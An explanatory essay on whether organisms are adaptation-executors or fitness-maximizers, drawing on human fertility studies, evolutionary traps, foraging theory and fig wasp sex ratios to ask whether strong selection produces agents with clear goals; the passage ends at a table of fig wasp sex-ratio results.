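# Adaptation-executors versus fitness-maximizers, and whether strong selection produces agents with clear goals

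## Adaptation-executors, fitness-maximizers and the question they raise

An adaptation-executor is an organism whose behaviour comes from inherited mechanisms that spread because they solved recurring problems for its ancestors, whether or not those mechanisms now help it leave descendants. A fitness-maximizer is an organism that would choose whatever leaves the most descendants in any situation, including ones its ancestors never met. The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides contrasted the two terms in 1992, during a dispute over how evolution explains human behaviour, and argued that real organisms are adaptation-executors.

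People have since used the contrast to ask a wider question, whether strong selection produces agents with clear goals. For some four billion years, natural selection has favoured designs that leave more copies of themselves. If the organisms it produced do not pursue descendants as such, one might conclude that strong selection tends to produce a bundle of habits and drives rather than an agent with a clear goal. One might equally conclude that natural selection was too weak, or acted on behaviour too indirectly, to be a fair test of what strong selection does. Deciding between these conclusions takes a good deal of biology, starting with some definitions.

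### Selection, fitness and adaptation

Natural selection follows from a few facts. Organisms reproduce, their offspring inherit their design, copying errors (mutations) occasionally alter that design, and some of these changes affect how much an organism reproduces. "Design" in this literature means organised structure and implies no designer. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, describe the result as a feedback loop. Most mutations disrupt the long sequence of events that reproduction requires, and they die out. A few improve a design's average ability to reproduce itself, and over generations the improved design replaces its rivals. The process has no foresight, so each change spreads because of how it performed under the conditions of its time. Chance also spreads some useless mutations, but it does not build complex working structures such as eyes.

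Fitness is the expected number of descendants (or gene copies) that an inherited design leaves, compared with its rivals. Because this is an expected number, lightning that kills a well-built animal before it breeds does not make the animal's design less fit. The anthropologist Donald Symons emphasizes this point in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990), where he treats fitness as a property of a kind of design, distinct from the number of children that one individual happens to have. Small differences in fitness compound. If one design leaves 1.01 offspring for every 1.00 that its rival leaves, the ratio between them grows by a factor of about 21,000 over a thousand generations, provided that bad luck does not remove the better design while it is still rare.

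A design can also spread through relatives, because they are more likely than strangers to carry it. Inclusive fitness therefore also counts an organism's effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness. The biologist William Hamilton worked out in the 1960s that a gene for helping spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is the relatedness of helper and helped, *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative gains, and *c* is the number the helper gives up. Full siblings have an *r* of one half, so a gene for helping them spreads only if the sibling gains more than two offspring for each one the helper gives up.

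An adaptation is an inherited mechanism that spread because it solved a recurring problem in past environments. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* gives much the same definition. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, also require that the mechanism develop anew in each generation, from genes together with stable features of the surroundings, and that it spread because it beat the alternatives that existed at the time. Many features of organisms don't meet this definition. Plants, for instance, release oxygen as a waste product of making their food, and animals' need for oxygen played no part in the evolution of leaves.

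An adaptation's ancestral environment, the "past environments" that shaped it, is a statistical composite of every past condition that affected how well the mechanism worked, weighted by how often each condition occurred and how much it mattered to fitness. It is not a single place or period, such as the African savannah or the Stone Age, and the composite for the human eye differs from the one for human language. The composite also includes patterns in how conditions varied. If predators hunted best under a full moon, for example, that regularity is part of it.

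Crisp agency is behaviour that can be predicted well, across many kinds of situation, by assuming that the agent consistently pursues one stable goal. Someone who understands chess, and knows only that a strong player wants to win, can predict a lot about her moves in positions that neither of them has seen before. Messy agency is behaviour that comes from many mechanisms, each tied to particular situations, and that cannot be predicted well from any single stable goal. A man who recoils from a harmless spider and then drives home without a seat belt is hard to describe as consistently pursuing survival or any other goal. A fitness-maximizer would be a crisp agent, but so would a creature that single-mindedly piled up food at the expense of its own breeding.

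### Measuring fitness in the present

From the late 1970s, some biologists and anthropologists tried to apply selection theory directly to human societies by asking whether people's current behaviour increases their reproduction. Richard Alexander, Laura Betzig, Robin Dunbar, Austin Hughes and Paul Turke were among the most prominent. Hughes argued in 1987 that biology can explain widespread current behaviour only through that behaviour's "contribution to inclusive fitness at the present time". In 1988 Dunbar proposed that the variety of social systems within a species comes from a single "deep structure rule", such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity", which produces different results in different circumstances.

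The research accompanying these views was careful and quantitative. Turke and Betzig (1985), in *Those Who Can Do*, began from the prediction that human behaviour will be adaptive, meaning that it promotes the greatest reproductive success. They also drew on the anthropologist William Irons, who had derived from it the narrower prediction that if people strive for wealth and status, those who get them should have more children. In 1983 they collected the genealogies of all 446 inhabitants of Ifaluk, an atoll of about half a square mile in the western Carolines. Most households earned 10 to 30 dollars a month from dried coconut. Thirteen men, ten of them schoolteachers, had full-time jobs that paid between one and three dollars an hour.

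The salaried men did have more children. Turke and Betzig summed the birth rates of living men at each age to estimate lifetime totals of 7.99 children for men who had ever drawn a salary and 4.05 for men with neither a salary nor chiefly standing. The wives of full-time salaried men had their first child at about 19 and a half, about three years earlier than other men's wives. Turke and Betzig also checked whether jobs had gone to men who already had large families, and found that nearly all of the salaried men had got their posts before or just after their first children were born.

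Chiefs were an exception, with an estimated total of 3.30 children, well under the island's average of 5.35. Turke and Betzig suspected sterility from venereal disease, and pointed to one chief who had no children after more than forty years of marriage to three successive women. Without the suspected cases, the remaining chiefs averaged 6.0. Sterility may be the right explanation, but it was proposed after the fact, and even before the exclusions there were only seven male chiefs, too few to test it.

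The main finding has held up as a description. Nettle and Pollet (2008) report that wealthier people, particularly men, have more offspring in many societies. They also report that anthropologists and historians concluded from this that men strive for wealth and status to convert them into reproductive success. The problem with this conclusion is its claim that reproductive success is the men's goal.

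Symons argued that researchers cannot learn what a mechanism is for, or even whether one exists, by counting children. People who step out of the way of oncoming trucks presumably have more children than people who do not, but nobody would study human vision by comparing those numbers. The counts can also mislead. If fever helps the body fight infection, the individuals with the highest fevers may still leave fewer offspring than those who were never ill. A correlation between men's status and their number of children is also compatible with almost any psychology. Men might want children and see status as the means, want status and have children as a consequence, or want neither in particular and copy whoever seems to be doing well.

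Symons's objection to Dunbar's deep structure rule went further. He argued that a mind with only the rule "maximize your offspring" would be like a chess program with only the rule "win" (an analogy he took from Turke), because such a rule specifies a goal but includes no way to reach it. In any case, he added, people in industrial societies knowingly have far fewer children than they could.

### From selection pressure to present behaviour

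Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue that present conditions cannot explain why an organism has the mechanisms it has, because causes come before effects. An organism's genes are fixed at conception, so the selection that assembled them could not have responded to the world in which the organism then grows up. When behaviour is adaptive today, it is because present conditions still resemble past ones in the respects that the underlying mechanism depends on.

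They describe five steps for explaining any present behaviour. Their example is from the Israeli kibbutz, a communal settlement, where unrelated boys and girls who grew up together in small groups from infancy showed little sexual interest in one another as adults.

1. The first step is general theory: what selection favours and why. Here the relevant part is that inbreeding lowers fitness, because close relatives tend to carry the same harmful recessive genes (which do their damage when a child inherits two copies) and because inbreeding can increase the burden of disease.
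2. Next comes the form that this pressure took in the history of the species. Tooby and Cosmides argue that ancestral humans carried enough harmful genes, and met enough disease, for inbreeding to be costly, and that they lived in groups where incest was a real possibility. No one could inspect genes. But children who spent their first years in close company were usually kin, so early association was a reliable cue.
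3. The third step describes the adaptation that resulted. It appears to be a mechanism that takes the length of intimate contact in the first several years of life as its measure of relatedness and dampens later sexual interest accordingly. The literature calls it the Westermarck mechanism.
4. Then comes the environment in which particular individuals develop. On the kibbutz, the children who shared a nursery were not related.
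5. Behaviour is what the mechanism from step three produces when it meets the conditions in step four. The cue was present, so the mechanism ran, and people avoided partners who were available and genetically suitable.

According to Tooby and Cosmides, present-fitness researchers mistakenly leap from the first step to the fourth and fifth. Researchers who make that leap will ask how avoiding one's nursery companions increases fitness in the kibbutz. They might suggest that strangers are easier to deceive than people one has known since infancy, and so make more manipulable mates. If that explanation fails, they can always propose another local advantage. On the five-step account, no such advantage is needed, because whether the avoidance now helps, harms or has no effect on fitness is irrelevant to why it happens.

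The kibbutz case clearly separates the two kinds of organism. Everyone on a kibbutz could know which children were siblings, and a fitness-maximizer would use that knowledge. The Westermarck mechanism takes a different input, so the knowledge does not affect it. However, Tooby and Cosmides call the mechanism "putatively" species-typical, so step three is a hypothesis supported by evidence, not an established fact. The loss of fitness may also have been tiny, since there were other people to marry. The case shows a mechanism responding to the wrong thing, but not that human behaviour as a whole departs far from maximizing fitness.

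Two years later, Tooby and Cosmides stated this conclusion in the sentence that gave the subject its name: "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." Over many generations, selection built the mechanisms that regulate behaviour, but it cannot adjust what an animal does in a particular situation. If Susan salts her eggs, it is useful to ask what evolved taste for salt she has, if any, and how that taste matched the body's need for salt and the chances of finding it in the past. How the salt increases Susan's own fitness has no clear bearing on why she reaches for it. Tooby and Cosmides allow that some evolved mechanisms do seek goals, but they expect goals like "stay warm" or "protect your infant". They think a goal like "have as many offspring as possible" is probably impossible to build into any computational system. That claim is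 much stronger than the rest of their argument needs, and it rests partly on the point that no creature can learn within one lifetime what raises fitness.

### Alexander's reply

The other side did not accept this description of its views. In *Epigenetic Rules and Darwinian Algorithms* (1990), which appeared in the same journal volume as the papers by Symons and by Tooby and Cosmides, Alexander argued for studying behaviour first. He reasoned that selection changes mechanisms only through the behaviour they produce, and that an investigator who does not know what a behaviour achieves cannot know what mechanism to look for. He complained that Symons had demanded that others identify mechanisms but had described none himself.

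His more interesting argument concerned Tibetan polyandry, in which one woman marries several men. Crook and Crook had reported that it raised reproductive success under certain local conditions. Symons replied that those conditions included landlords, taxes, monasteries and inherited estates, none of which had existed for long enough to shape an adaptation, so polyandry could not be one. Alexander agreed that there are no genes for polyandry, but argued that selection could have favoured genes for weighing advantages and disadvantages well. People with such genes would adopt polyandry where it benefits them and abandon it where it does not. He gave the example of his father, a farmer who read about new methods, such as contour planting, in agricultural magazines and used the ones that seemed likely to work on his land. Although no gene exists for contour planting, Alexander thought it reasonable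 to predict that choices of this kind would, on average, increase the chooser's reproduction.

He also argued that this can work without anyone wanting descendants. People may seek reputation, which tends to lead to power, then wealth, and then the means of raising children. They may never think about reproductive success, and may indignantly deny that it is their aim.

The remaining disagreement is smaller than the tone of the exchange suggests. Alexander says that the decision-making he has in mind produces reproductively appropriate choices "in the environments of history", and with that qualification he concedes the causal point. The ability to weigh costs and benefits is an inherited mechanism with an evolutionary history, like any other. Even the studies of present behaviour relied on assumptions about the past. *Food Sharing on Ifaluk*, which tested whether gifts of food followed Hamilton's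 inequality, had to assume that close kin were available to help one another throughout human evolution.

The remaining disagreement is about how broad evolved mechanisms are. If they are narrow, each tied to its own cue, a small change in the environment can make behaviour maladaptive, but if they include a broad capacity for judging what is beneficial, behaviour will stay adaptive through a great deal of change. Alexander added that other people were the most important part of the environment in human evolution, and that this part has changed less than critics suppose.

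Symons objected that the broad version is a tautology and not a hypothesis about the mind, because it proposes only that people have whatever machinery makes them behave adaptively, to whatever extent they do. That seems fair against a bare appeal to good judgement. It is less fair against the particular abilities Alexander names, imitating people who succeed and avoiding the example of people who fail, because those are definite enough to study. But these abilities need some visible mark of success, and the marks he mentions are wealth and rank. So even the broad mechanism, once spelled out, tracks something that went along with reproduction rather than reproduction itself.

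The advocates of narrow mechanisms also had gaps in their evidence. As late as 2002, Smith noted in *Three Styles in the Evolutionary Analysis of Human Behavior* that very little of their research had set out to document the specialised mechanisms they proposed. The main exception was work by Cosmides and Tooby on how people detect cheats in social exchange. This matters for how later writers use the slogan, because the argument that organisms execute adaptations is close to a matter of logic, while the claim that those adaptations are numerous and narrow is empirical and had much thinner support. An organism with a single, very general evolved mechanism for choosing its actions would still be an adaptation-executor, and it might have quite clear goals.

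### The chess program

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence, brought the distinction to readers well outside biology. His example was the taste bud. Sugar and fat were scarce and valuable in the ancestral environment, and people who liked them left more descendants, until the liking became universal. People now have the same tastes amid cheap sweets and burgers, where calories are plentiful but other nutrients may not be. *Adaptation Executors*, a later reference entry by Yudkowsky and Grognor, describes how a fitness-maximizing sense of taste would respond to such a diet by making lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant. Human taste doesn't do this, and evolution is far too slow to have caught up with so recent a change in diet.

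Yudkowsky compared the organism to a tool. A screwdriver made for cross-headed screws does not change shape to fit a slotted one, because its purpose existed only in the designer's mind. Taste buds evolved without even a designer, through many generations of ancestors who liked sugar and reproduced successfully.

A serious objection soon followed. It holds that organisms maximize fitness by executing adaptations, just as a chess program maximizes by executing instructions. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, did nothing but execute instructions, yet nobody would deny on those grounds that it was trying to win. According to the objection, the contrast between executing adaptations and maximizing fitness confuses an explanation of how with an explanation of why.

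The objection is right that the two explanations are compatible, since the first three of Tooby and Cosmides's steps explain why a mechanism exists and the last two explain what it does today. It is also right that everything executes something. But mechanisms differ in what they do when inputs leave the range that shaped them. For example, one chess program might look ahead and score the positions it could reach, while another looks up a good reply in an enormous table of positions from past games. The two are hard to tell apart against an opponent who follows familiar lines. If the knights and bishops are swapped in the starting position, however, the first program still plays well, while the second has no entry for the position. On this test, the kibbutz mechanism is much more like the table.

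Even the searching program, however, is only partly a maximizer. Deep Blue could not look ahead to the end of most games, so it scored positions by stand-ins for winning, such as the pieces each side had left. If the rules had changed so that losing pieces was an advantage, it would still have favored positions where it had more pieces, and it would have played badly. How far a system counts as a maximizer therefore depends on how wide a range of conditions it can cope with, and the useful question about an organism is how wide that range is.

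A second version of the objection is that organisms maximize *expected* fitness, with expectations that come from the ancestral past and are sometimes out of date. But if "expected" means "as would have been true for the ancestors", then overeating and avoiding one's nursery companions both count as maximizing, and it becomes hard to name a behaviour that would not. An observer who knows that a man likes sugar can predict what he will do in front of a new dessert. Describing him as maximizing the fitness that his ancestors' world would lead one to expect gives no better prediction, and the observer would have to work out that he likes sugar before predicting anything from that description.

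The idea of maximization can still be useful in biology. Tooby and Cosmides accept it as a thought experiment that can guide research, and they mention the marginal value theorem as a success. According to the theorem, a forager should leave a patch of food once its rate of return there falls to the average for the whole habitat, including travel time. Foraging animals come close to doing this. Tooby and Cosmides think such a match must itself be explained by some mechanism inside the forager.

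### Three claims that the word "maximize" runs together

Much of the disagreement comes from the different meanings of "maximize." Saying that an organism maximizes fitness by doing something may mean that doing it raised fitness in the past, that the organism's way of choosing would also raise fitness in new conditions, or that the organism represents fitness as its goal and picks its actions accordingly.

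The claim about the past is true of every adaptation by definition, and all parties to the dispute accepted it. It implies almost nothing about what sort of agent an organism is, because it is also true of body parts such as kneecaps.

The claim about new conditions separates a fitness-maximizer from an adaptation-executor, and it can hold to different degrees. The Ifaluk study offers limited evidence on it. A government salary was new on the atoll, men sought it, and it brought them more children. But its effects were familiar, since it bought food and made a man attractive as a husband, as a good supply of fish presumably always had. The kibbutz altered one thing that a mechanism relied on, the link between growing up together and being kin, and the mechanism went wrong.

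Almost nobody in the dispute claimed that organisms represent fitness as a goal. Tooby and Cosmides denied it outright, and Alexander said that reproductive success might be foreign to a person's conscious motives. Whether organisms represent fitness is also independent of the claim about new conditions. A creature with no idea of fitness might still do well in many new settings if its cues were broad enough, while one that wanted only descendants might do badly through ignorance. It is easy to show that animals do not think about fitness, but showing that their behaviour fails to promote it requires separate evidence.

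### Three readings and what each predicts

If organisms are adaptation-executors and behave maladaptively when their environment changes, there are at least three interpretations of what this implies about strong selection in general. A single case like the kibbutz cannot show which is right, because all three predict it.

On one reading, organisms are not fitness-maximizers because natural selection was too weak. Selection strength is how reliably a difference in fitness changes which designs persist, given population size, the supply of mutations and the time available. When selection is weak, luck decides much of the outcome and small improvements get lost. Selection also acts on behaviour only indirectly, through a genome that builds a body and a learning brain, rather than on each decision the brain makes. If weakness is the explanation, stronger selection should bring organisms closer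 to fitness-maximizing. Species with huge populations and a long history of selection should cope better with novelty than species without them, and a process that corrected individual decisions should do better than one that only sorted genomes. This prediction makes sense for selection across varied conditions, where a design that copes with the unfamiliar gets some reward for it. In an unchanging world, stronger selection would only fit organisms more tightly to that world.

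A second reading is that selection favours the mess. Every organism is a bounded agent, with limited knowledge, memory, planning depth or learning time, so it cannot hope to work out how each choice affects the number of its descendants. A rule like "lose interest in those you grew up with" is quick, takes little computation and was nearly always right in the ancestral environment. If this reading is correct, even the best available design would work only in the situations it was shaped for. More selection would add mechanisms and tune them more finely, but behaviour would still fail outside those situations.

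The sense organs give this some support. Vision is among the most refined products of selection known, and Tooby and Cosmides stress how specialised it is. Frogs have bug detectors in the retina, and rabbits have a device that responds to hawks. Tooby and Cosmides argue that no visual system could recover a three-dimensional scene from a flat pattern of light without built-in assumptions about the world. So here very strong selection led to more specialisation. But eyes supply information rather than choose goals, and an agent with perfectly clear goals would also want good eyes with the same assumptions built in. Evidence about agency has to come from how animals choose.

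The remaining possibility is that selection does produce agents with clear goals other than fitness. An intermediate goal is something that an organism values for its own sake, such as food or status, and that tended to raise fitness in the past. An organism might pursue one such goal, or a stable weighting of several, with complete consistency. In a new environment it would fail to maximize fitness, but it would still plan, make sacrifices and get around obstacles to reach what it values, even while it reproduced less. Its choices among different goods would also be consistent.

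Symons recounts observations of the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa. About half the men smoke tobacco and cannabis, both recent arrivals there. Smokers would walk four and a half hours to a village, work for two hours and walk back the same day, for a supply that lasted twelve hours. Heavy smokers passed up many chances to earn food and goods, and among Efe men wealth is associated with getting wives. The smokers pursued their supply flexibly and with determination, unlike a program that has no response stored for a new situation, even though smoking, as far as anyone can tell, lowers their fitness. But a strong desire for one thing does not amount to a single stable goal. To call an Efe smoker a crisp agent, we would need to know whether he trades tobacco against food, and food against marriage, at rates that stay the same from one occasion to the next.

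## How humans and other animals behave when their environment changes

The richest populations in history now have the fewest children. Their members could feed far larger families than their ancestors could, and nearly all the children would survive, so a fitness-maximizer would have many children. According to *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, behavioural ecologists (who study how behaviour serves reproduction in a given environment) have assumed for this reason that people in industrial societies are unlikely to be maximizing fitness. That may partly explain why they studied such people so little.

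### Small families in rich societies

Counting children is not enough to show whether having a small family lowers the parents' fitness. Parents have limited money and time, and if two well-provided children survive, marry and reproduce much better than eight poorly provided ones, the parents of two may end up with more descendants. Several mathematical models show that this could happen, but testing it requires data on grandchildren and, ideally, later generations.

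Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, followed three generations of Finns through the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, using church registers that the law required clergymen to keep. They found that the more children a woman had, the less well those children tended to do in turn, so births alone were a poor guide to her long-term success.

In 1995 the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan and colleagues looked for the same trade-off among 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Men with fewer children had better educated and better paid children. But those children did not make up the difference by having more children of their own, so a small family did not increase a man's number of grandchildren. The study covered only men and stopped at the grandchildren.

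Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, had much better data. They started from the 14,192 births at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929, left out people they could not trace and those who emigrated for good before age 60, and kept 13,672. They used Swedish registers to identify these people's descendants up to the end of 2009. By then nearly all of the cohort's grandchildren had been born, though many great-grandchildren had not.

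Small families did bring social advantages. After adjustment for the parents' social position, cohort members from families of seven or more children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation lower than members from families of one or two. They also went to university less often and had lower incomes. Most of these differences persisted in weaker form among the cohort's children and grandchildren. Coming from a small family helped most when the parents were well off.

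The advantages did not lead to more descendants. Children in large families were somewhat more likely to die young, but in later generations, coming from a small family brought no benefit in survival, marriage or number of children. Social position had a separate effect. Sons of higher-status parents had more children than sons of lower-status parents, mainly because fewer of them remained childless, which resembles what Turke and Betzig found on Ifaluk. This effect disappeared in the next generation and reversed in the one after that.

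Goodman and colleagues also compared each cohort member's number of children with an estimate of that person's long-term fitness. For every living descendant, they took the number of further children that a Swede of the same age, sex and family size could expect, multiplied it by relatedness (a half for a child, a quarter for a grandchild, and so on), and added up the results. The estimate rose in a nearly straight line with the number of children across the whole range. If a moderate family size were best, it would have leveled off or fallen. The average cohort member had 1.7 children, far fewer than would have produced the most descendants.

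People in these comparisons were not randomly assigned a number of children. Couples with six may have been unusually healthy, and a couple who stopped at two might have done worse with six. The cohort also comes from one part of one country with an unusually generous welfare state. Still, health and luck would have to explain a great deal for 1.7 children to be the fitness-maximizing number, and the Albuquerque result also suggests that it isn't.

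Researchers disagree about the psychology behind this. Kaplan proposes that people evolved to strive for wealth and status, for themselves and their children, and to balance family size against those goals. This worked as long as wealth and status predicted which children would survive and reproduce. In a modern economy, almost every child survives, but spending more on children's education keeps raising their wages. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002) conclude that people now have fewer children, and produce and consume more wealth, than would maximize their fitness. A simpler explanation, which *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* calls "adaptive lag", is that selection shaped a desire for sex rather than a psychology for choosing family size, and contraception has separated sex from reproduction.

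Both accounts treat low fertility as a mistake by the standard of fitness, but they describe different kinds of agent. In Kaplan's account, parents plan over decades and forgo another child they might enjoy for the sake of an intermediate goal. In the adaptive-lag account, parents need not be aiming for a small family. The Swedish results fit Kaplan's account slightly better, since parents with few children did get the social advantages he thinks they seek. However, their children would have had those advantages even if the parents had not been seeking them.

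### Evolutionary traps

An evolutionary trap occurs when a cue that once led an animal to a good choice now leads it to a bad one, because the environment has changed faster than the animal's response to the cue. In *Beetles on the Bottle*, Gwynne and Rentz (1983) described male jewel beetles of the species *Julodimorpha bakewelli* trying to mate with discarded beer bottles in Western Australia. The females are large, brown and shiny with a dimpled surface, and the bottles were also brown and shiny, with small glass bumps. Gwynne and Rentz put four bottles on open ground, and two of them attracted beetles within half an hour. They saw six males on bottles in all. The males kept trying to mate, including one that was being attacked by ants.

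The explanation is plausible, though the sample was only six beetles. For most of the species' history, a male that approached anything large, brown, shiny and dimpled would have found a female, so he had no need to check further. A bottle has these features to a greater degree than any female does.

Robertson, Rehage and Sih (2013), in *Ecological Novelty and the Emergence of Evolutionary Traps*, classify traps by what has changed. People can make a poor option look better, as the bottle makers did, or make a good option worse without changing how it looks, as farmers do when they mow a meadow before the chicks nesting in it can fly. Both changes can also happen together. The kibbutz nursery is like the mown meadow, because growing up together still felt the same but no longer indicated kinship.

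Symons discusses the Efe smokers for a similar purpose. About a third of Efe women smoke too, and smoking obviously damages smokers' health. Men who smoke also have less property and poorer marriage prospects. Symons complains that researchers who expect behaviour to be adaptive respond by looking for a hidden benefit. He sees no reason to expect one from drugs so new to the Efe. He would rather use the drugs to learn which brain mechanisms they act on, just as the sugar, salt and fat in fast food can show what human appetite evolved to seek.

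The evidence that smoking reduces the Efe's fitness is indirect. Symons gives no counts of children, and although smoking might make men poor, poverty might also lead them to smoke. The smokers also differ from the beetles in a way that matters for the question of agency. A beetle on a bottle has presumably mistaken it for a female, and might leave if he had better eyesight or a better test. A man who walks for nine hours in a day to get tobacco knows what he is getting. More knowledge would not correct his behavior, because he wants something that does not help him reproduce.

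Lists of evolutionary traps cannot show how often animals go wrong, because biologists publish reports of beetles on beer bottles but not of the many other insects that ignored the bottles. Symons also points out that an environment counts as new if even one feature that a species is adapted to lies outside that feature's historical range. Gravity, temperature and most other things usually stay the same, so an animal in a "new" environment still does most things correctly. A fair assessment must include cases where researchers calculated the best behaviour in advance and then measured how close animals came to it.

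### When to leave a patch of food

The marginal value theorem, the foraging rule that Tooby and Cosmides counted as a success, is one such calculation. The biologist Eric Charnov published it in 1976. If a forager gains *g*(*t*) from staying *t* minutes in a patch and needs *τ* minutes to reach the next, its average rate of gain is *g*(*t*)/(*t* + *τ*). Setting the derivative of this average to zero shows that the forager should leave when its current rate of gain has fallen to the average: *g*′(*t*) = *g*(*t*)/(*t* + *τ*).

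Suppose a bird finds 60*t*/(*t* + 4) insects in its first *t* minutes in a patch, or 20 insects in two minutes and 30 in four. The bird should leave after two minutes if the next patch is one minute away, and after four minutes if it is four minutes away. The theorem therefore predicts both that stays will be longer when travel takes longer and by how much.

In *Optimal Foraging in Great Tits*, Cowie (1977) hid pieces of mealworm in pots of sawdust on artificial trees in an aviary. He increased the time it took to get to the food in a new pot by fitting cardboard lids that the birds had to prise off. The tits stayed longer at a pot when the next one would take more work to open, and their times came close to the prediction of optimal foraging theory once Cowie had allowed for the energy they spent. The birds' ancestors never encountered such lids, so this is modest evidence that whatever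 mechanism the birds use can cope with a new kind of delay.

The theorem fits less well across many experiments. Nonacs (2001), in *State Dependent Behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem*, surveyed 26 studies and found that foragers fairly consistently stayed longer than the theorem predicts. He suggested that animals are also balancing hunger and the danger of being eaten, which the theorem leaves out. Another reason may be that staying too long often does little harm. In the example with a four-minute journey, staying two minutes too long reduces the bird's rate of gain by 4%, while leaving two minutes too early reduces it by 11%.

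### Sex ratios in fig wasps

Biologists have made some of their most exact predictions about the proportion of sons a mother should produce. Fig wasps are well suited to testing these predictions. A female pollinating wasp crawls into a fig through an opening so narrow that she often loses her wings. She lays her eggs in the tiny flowers inside and, in many species, dies there. Her sons mate inside the fig and usually never leave it, while her mated daughters fly off to find other figs. Herre, Jandér and Machado (2008) point out in *Evolutionary Ecology of Figs and Their Associates* that researchers can often count all the sons and daughters a mother has in a fig, which in many species are all the offspring she will ever have. The mother can also control the sex of each egg, because fertilized eggs become daughters and unfertilized eggs become sons.

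William Hamilton showed in 1967 that a mother in this position should have more daughters than sons. If she is alone in the fig, her sons compete only with one another for mates, so she needs just enough sons to mate with all her daughters. If other mothers share the fig, extra sons can mate with their daughters too, so sons become more valuable.

In the simplest version of the argument, *n* mothers lay equal numbers of eggs in a fig. One makes a fraction *x* of her eggs sons, and the others each make a fraction *r* sons. She passes on her genes through her daughters, in proportion to 1 − *x*, and through her sons' matings. Her sons get a share *x*/(*x* + (*n* − 1)*r*) of all the females in the fig, who number (1 − *x*) + (*n* − 1)(1 − *r*) in units of one mother's brood. A value of *r* is stable if no mother gains by departing from it when all the others use it. Setting the derivative of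 her total from daughters and matings with respect to *x* to zero, and then putting *x* = *r*, gives *r* = (*n* − 1)/2*n*. This is a quarter sons for two mothers, a third for three, and close to a half for many.

The formula needs a correction for fig wasps, because inbreeding makes a mother more closely related to her daughters but not to her sons. The corrected formula is the original multiplied by (1 + *F*)/(1 + 2*F*), where *F* measures inbreeding from 0 to 1. For *F* = 0.2, two mothers sharing a fig should each produce 3 sons in every 14 offspring, or about 21%.

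Greeff and Kjellberg (2022), in *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*, compared these predictions with 36 data sets from 25 species. The proportion of sons almost always changed in the predicted direction. Lone mothers produced about 12% sons on average, and the proportion fell in only 2 of 33 data sets when a second mother was present. The exact proportions often differed from the predictions, mostly because mothers who shared a fig had too many daughters. On average, the proportion of sons was 1.5 percentage points below the prediction with two mothers and 4.3 points below with three.

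Greeff and Kjellberg also calculated how much these errors matter. In a population where everyone else had equal numbers of sons and daughters, a lone mother who had only 10% sons would gain 80% in fitness. Fine adjustments matter far less. If two mothers each lay 210 eggs and one has the ideal 45 sons, the other can have anywhere from 42 to 48 and lose no more than about 0.1% in fitness. Selection therefore favoured a bias towards daughters much more strongly than it favoured perfecting that bias.

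The wasps get this close by following a very simple procedure. In the species studied, a mother lays mostly sons first and mostly daughters afterwards. If the fig is crowded and she runs out of places to lay, the eggs she hasn't laid are mostly daughters, so her proportion of sons rises without her counting her rivals. In about half of these species, mothers also lay extra sons when other mothers are present. Some may also respond to how many eggs the other mothers lay. Greeff and Newman (2010), in *Optimal sex allocation in a fig wasp*, found that a model in which mothers respond to both their own and the other mother's number of eggs explained their data 36 times better than one in which they respond only to their own. Large clutches still had too few sons, which typically reduced fitness by about 1%.

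### Common and rare situations

In some fig wasp species, a fig nearly always holds one mother, while in others several mothers often share a fig. In a 1987 paper in *Nature*, Edward Allen Herre used this variation to ask whether wasps do best in the situations their ancestors met most often. The dead mothers remain in the figs of many species, so he could count how often each situation arose in the wild. He could then compare how well different species coped with the same situation when it was common for some and rare for others.

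He found that accuracy followed experience. Species in which mothers regularly shared figs adjusted their proportion of sons better than species in which they seldom did. A later chapter, *Selective Regime and Fig Wasp Sex Ratios* (2001), extended the comparison to 15 species. Departures from the predicted optimum were fewest in the situations that the wasps met most often, and individual mothers also behaved most alike in those situations. Closely related species were hardly more similar than distant ones, which suggested that the behaviour evolves quickly when conditions change. (Greeff and Kjellberg dispute this last point, citing a comparison that did find an effect of ancestry.)

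In all tests of this kind, when an animal departs from a calculated optimum, either the animal or the calculation may be wrong. The design gets around this problem because a flawed formula would give errors in common and rare situations alike, unless its flaws happened to be worst in the situations that a given species seldom met. Researchers can also measure how often each situation occurs without relying on the formula.

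These studies still have several weaknesses. They mostly compare averages, though the theory is about what each mother does. More than a tenth of the young wasps often die before anyone can count them, and if sons and daughters die at different rates, the sex ratio counted will differ from the ratio among the eggs. Some figs contain two wasp species that look alike, so researchers may have overestimated the number of mothers competing with one another.

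Greeff and Kjellberg object to judging natural selection by what wasps do in situations that rarely or never occur, since selection had no chance to act on them. That objection is fair when testing whether selection works, but the rare situations are the informative ones for finding out what kind of agent it produces. A wasp that was trying to maximize its descendants, and could tell how many rivals it had, would do equally well whether that number was common or rare for its species. Real wasps do better with the numbers their ancestors often encountered.

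Herre's result is consistent with both weak selection and selection for simple procedures tied to particular situations, so it does not show why this is so. A mistake that persists in a common situation would be better evidence.

### A costly mistake in a familiar setting

Greeff, Mnguni and Warren (2025), in *Historical constraints and heterospecific interference lead to maladaptive sex ratio changes*, report a maladaptive response in *Ceratosolen arabicus*, the wasp that pollinates the sycamore fig. It sometimes shares figs with two other wasp species that also lay their eggs from inside the fig. These wasps do not mate with the pollinator's young, so the pollinator gains nothing by having more sons when they are present. In South Africa's Kruger National Park, Greeff and colleagues let single pollinators into young figs, either alone or about half an hour after a female of another species.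 They analysed 20 clutches with 4,082 offspring.

| Situation of the pollinator | Sons | Fitness lost through fewer eggs | Fitness lost through the wrong proportion of sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 10% | none | none |
| With *Sycophaga sycomori* | 16% | 19% | 5% |
| With *Ceratosolen galili* | 25% | 27% | 12% |

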